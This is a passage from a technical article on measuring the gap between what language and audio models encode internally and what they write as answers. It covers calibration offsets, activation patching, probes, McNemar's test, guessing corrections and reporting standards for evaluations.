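Part of the decision-rule gap can be closed without knowing any correct answers. For each prompt, Peng and Nuchged averaged the probability that a model gave to each option over all the clips, after rescaling the four options to sum to 1. Let $\hat p_k$ be the average for option $k$, and let $G$ be the geometric mean of the four averages, which is the fourth root of their product. The correction adds this offset to the option's logit:

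$$b_k = \log \frac{G}{\hat p_k}, \qquad G = (\hat p_1\, \hat p_2\, \hat p_3\, \hat p_4)^{1/4}$$

An option that the model scores higher on average gets a lower offset. If the averages are 0.55 for "happy" and 0.15 for each of the other three options, the offsets are −0.97 and +0.32, so "happy" loses 1.3 logits relative to each of the others.

Peng and Nuchged added the offsets only at the first step of the answer, let the model generate normally and graded the text. Accuracy rose in all ten conditions, by 0.010 to 0.139. The largest gain took Qwen2.5-Omni from 0.527 to 0.666 on CREMA-D, while Phi-4-MM rose only from 0.279 to 0.319. The gains equal 27% to 87% of the decision-rule gaps. Before generating, they had recorded the accuracy that the offsets should produce, and all ten results were within 0.006 of the prediction. This supports their view that a stable preference for certain options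 causes part of the gap.

The correction assumes that the true answers are evenly spread over the options, as they nearly were here. If 55% of the clips had been happy, the same offsets would have penalised a correct tendency to answer "happy". The correction also needs a batch of similar inputs, so it cannot be applied to a single question.

### Replacing what the reader found

To test whether the models used the decodable information, Peng and Nuchged edited hidden states one to four layers below the top. They paired clips in which the same speaker said the same words with different emotions, and copied part of one clip's state into the run on the other. They compared three parts, each made up of four directions: those of the option letters' output rows, four outside these that a trained classifier used to predict emotion, and four chosen at random.

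Replacing the option directions changed the answer more often than the random replacement did, by 1.8 to 36.3 percentage points. Replacing the emotion directions outside the option directions had an effect of at most 2.1 points. This second replacement reliably moved answers towards the other clip's emotion in only one condition, Qwen2-Audio on CREMA-D, by 1.1 points.

In that condition, they repeated the edit at layer 20 of 32. The logit of the other clip's emotion rose by 0.19 relative to the average of the other three options, but the answer switched to that emotion only 1.4 percentage points more often than after a random edit. The information reached the output but was usually too weak to change which option had the highest logit.

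These results put a limit on the influence of the four chosen directions, not on that of everything outside the option rows. Replacing the whole state changed 88.3% of Audio-Flamingo-3's answers on CREMA-D, while replacing the option directions changed 11.8%, so much of what determined that model's answer at the edited layer lay outside the option directions. For Phi-4-MM, even replacing the option directions did not reliably transfer the other clip's emotion, so its small effects are hard to interpret.

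*Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025), a text-only study, trained one probe to predict the correct option and another to predict the model's choice. The second probe was more accurate, often above 90%. The hidden states thus represented the model's upcoming choice, even when it was wrong, more clearly than the correct answer.

### From four options to open answers

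Peng and Nuchged tested only single-token answers from a fixed set of four, and several parts of the method depend on that restriction. They list free-form answers among the cases where results may differ.

The coverage gap depends on the chosen set of options. Over the whole vocabulary, the logits are $z = Wx$, where $x$ is the hidden state and $W$ is the output matrix. The vocabulary is normally much larger than the hidden state, so if the columns of $W$ are linearly independent, a linear formula recovers $x$ from $z$. A rule fitted to all the logits could then do anything a linear reader of the state could do, and there would be no coverage gap apart from fitting error. The 0.368 for Phi-4-MM therefore measures only what is missing from the logits of four particular letters.

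The state reader also needs many examples of each class. It can learn "angry" from more than a thousand clips, but most birthplaces in a set of factual questions appear only a few times. A researcher can instead train a probe to rank candidate answers, but the probe's score then depends on which candidates are included, and subtracting generated accuracy from it no longer gives a meaningful gap. Open answers may also span several tokens, allow several wordings or come after reasoning, so one hidden state may not correspond to the whole answer.

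Success on multiple-choice questions transfers poorly to open answers. *LongAudioSpan* (2026) asked five commercial models the same questions about long recordings in both formats. When a model chose the correct option, its open answer scored 53.8 out of 100 on average, compared with 34.1 when it chose a wrong one. The multiple-choice result predicted the quality of the open answer only modestly better than chance, with an AUC of 0.65.

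### A paired table

Suppose a researcher measures a pairwise margin and grades the generated text on 200 items, with these invented results:

| | Text correct | Text wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin positive | 90 | 40 | 130 |
| Margin negative | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 200 |

The pairwise margin is right on 65% of items and the text on 50%. McNemar's test asks whether such a difference could be chance. It ignores the 150 items on which the measures agree, since these add the same amount to both totals. If the two measures had the same underlying success rate, each of the other 50 items would be equally likely to favour either one, like a coin toss. With $b = 40$ and $c = 10$, the usual statistic is

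$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b - c| - 1)^2}{b + c} = \frac{29^2}{50} = 16.8$$

This corresponds to a probability of about 0.00004 of a split at least this uneven. An exact calculation, which treats each disagreement as a fair coin toss, gives about 0.00002. The exact test is usually used when few items disagree, and the software library *evalci* (2026) switches to it when fewer than 25 do. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, argue that the exact test is too conservative and prefer a variant that counts only half the probability of the observed split. The choice makes no practical difference for a split of 40 to 10.

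The test can't be computed from the totals alone. The same 65% and 50% could come from 80 items right only on the margin, 50 right only in the text, 50 right on both and 20 right on neither. The two measures would then disagree on 130 items instead of 50, and the statistic would be 6.5.

Babarytskyi and colleagues compared two measures on the same 1,444 sentence pairs, using the instruction-tuned Gemma-3-4b. Comparing the probabilities of the two sentences was right and the prompted choice wrong on 10.4% of pairs (roughly 150), while the reverse occurred on 6.9% (roughly 100). The net difference of 3.5 percentage points was small but statistically significant ($p = 0.002$). Both measures were margins, since the prompted choice came from the letters' log-probabilities and not from generated text.

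The 10 items in the smaller cell can matter too. With greedy decoding, a negative pairwise margin means the model could not have begun with the scored token, so these answers probably begin differently or use different wording. *LongAudioSpan* found cases with a different cause. Excluding partly correct open answers, 19% of cases were correct only in multiple choice and 6% only as open answers. On one question, all five models gave the right answer in their own words, but four chose a more dramatic wrong option when shown the list of choices.

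### Why 65% against 50% misleads

McNemar's test can show that the two success rates differ, but not that the model has computed more correct answers than it writes, because a model that had computed none would also get a significant result. If such a model's margins were positive at random and its generated answers were always wrong, it would be right on the margin alone on about 100 of the 200 items and right in the text alone on none, which gives a statistic of about 98.

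The standard correction for guessing assumes that the model knows a share $k$ of the answers and guesses the rest with success rate $c$. Its observed accuracy is then

$$a = k + (1 - k)\,c, \qquad\text{so}\qquad k = \frac{a - c}{1 - c}$$

For a choice between two answers, $c = 0.5$, so the 65% becomes $(0.65 - 0.5)/0.5 = 30\%$. For open generation with many possible answers, $c$ is almost zero, so the 50% stays about the same. The correction moves the two-choice score from 15 points above the generation score to about 20 points below it.

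*MuseBench* (2026) uses this formula to compare questions with different numbers of options. With $n$ options, it gives the same result as awarding 1 point for each correct answer and deducting $1/(n-1)$ for each wrong one. In the example, 130 points minus 70 leaves 60, or 30% of 200. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) applied this scoring rule, which comes from school exams, to language models.

The corrected figure depends on the strong assumptions that the model has either fully computed an answer or has no information about it, that a computed answer always gets a positive margin, and that a guess is equally likely to favour either candidate. The example contradicts these assumptions. The corrected figure is 60 answers, but the model wrote 100 correctly, and guessing almost never produces a correct written answer. The margin was negative on 10 of those 100.

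Guesses may also be better or worse than a coin toss:

- *Weak foils or shortcuts.* *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (2025) notes that models may beat random guessing when they see only the answer choices. If such shortcuts gave 60% without any knowledge, the corrected figure would be 12.5%.
- *Attractive foils.* On sentences that address someone by name, the 19 models in the Ukrainian study favoured the correct form only 15.3% of the time. The correction gives −69%, which cannot be a share of known answers. The models consistently preferred the wrong form.

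Controls for priors, such as role swaps and blank prompts, can help estimate the guessing rate. Generated answers need a separate guessing rate. If the model has to write one of four letters, guessing succeeds 25% of the time, and the rate is not far below that for a counting task with answers from 1 to 9. For unrestricted text, *FactoryBench* (2026) argues that no meaningful guessing rate exists, leaves the scores uncorrected and warns against comparing their size with that of corrected scores.

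The 40 items with a positive margin and wrong text look like weaker evidence that the model computed the correct answer, because random margins would have been positive on about 50 of the 100 items it answered wrongly. A stricter comparison uses the full-vocabulary margin or requires the correct answer to beat many good foils, which would rarely happen by chance.

### What to report

Papers should report the four counts in the paired table, the number of excluded items and the reason for each exclusion, so that readers can recalculate any percentage. Different questions require different percentages. For example, the 40 items with a positive margin and a wrong text are 20% of all items, 40% of the items with wrong texts and 31% of the items with positive margins.

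Every rate needs a confidence interval. In the example, the 95% Wilson intervals, a standard choice for proportions, are 58% to 71% for the margin and 43% to 57% for the text. The paired difference is 15 points, with an approximate interval of 8 to 22. The corrected margin score of 30% has a wider interval of 16% to 43% because the correction doubles the uncertainty. Intervals are most useful when the sample is small. *RDF-Based Structured Quality Assessment Representation of Multilingual LLM Evaluations* (2025) compared two models in German and found a difference of 14.3 points in one setting, but McNemar's test gave $p = 0.39$. With five or fewer disagreements, the exact version of McNemar's test cannot give a p-value as low as 0.05.

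Repeated measurements of one item are not independent, so they should not be counted as separate items. If the researcher ran each of the 200 questions with four prompts and got the same results every time, treating them as 800 questions would raise the statistic from 16.8 to 70.8 without any new evidence. Peng and Nuchged therefore treated all of a speaker's clips and prompts as one group when they calculated intervals. This left ten independent groups for VESUS, so its intervals are less precise than one would expect from 10,073 clips.

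A study should keep failed parses in the denominator of its main accuracy result and report how many there were. If 100 of the 200 texts give the correct answer and 20 have no readable answer, accuracy is 50%, and dropping those 20 would raise it to 56%. The study should also count answers cut off by the token limit separately, describe the parser, and check the parser's decisions by hand.

For a fitted reader, the report should state which data trained it and how those data differ from the test items. Peng and Nuchged tested their readers on speakers who were not in the training data, and chose every setting using the training speakers. Ruscio and Thompson fitted their readers on 1,500 questions and tested them on 500 others. The label-free correction calculated its offsets from the test clips without using their labels, and a report should disclose that too. Choosing a layer also counts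 as fitting. If the readers for 36 layers gave independent random answers to 200 two-way items, the best would still score about 57%.
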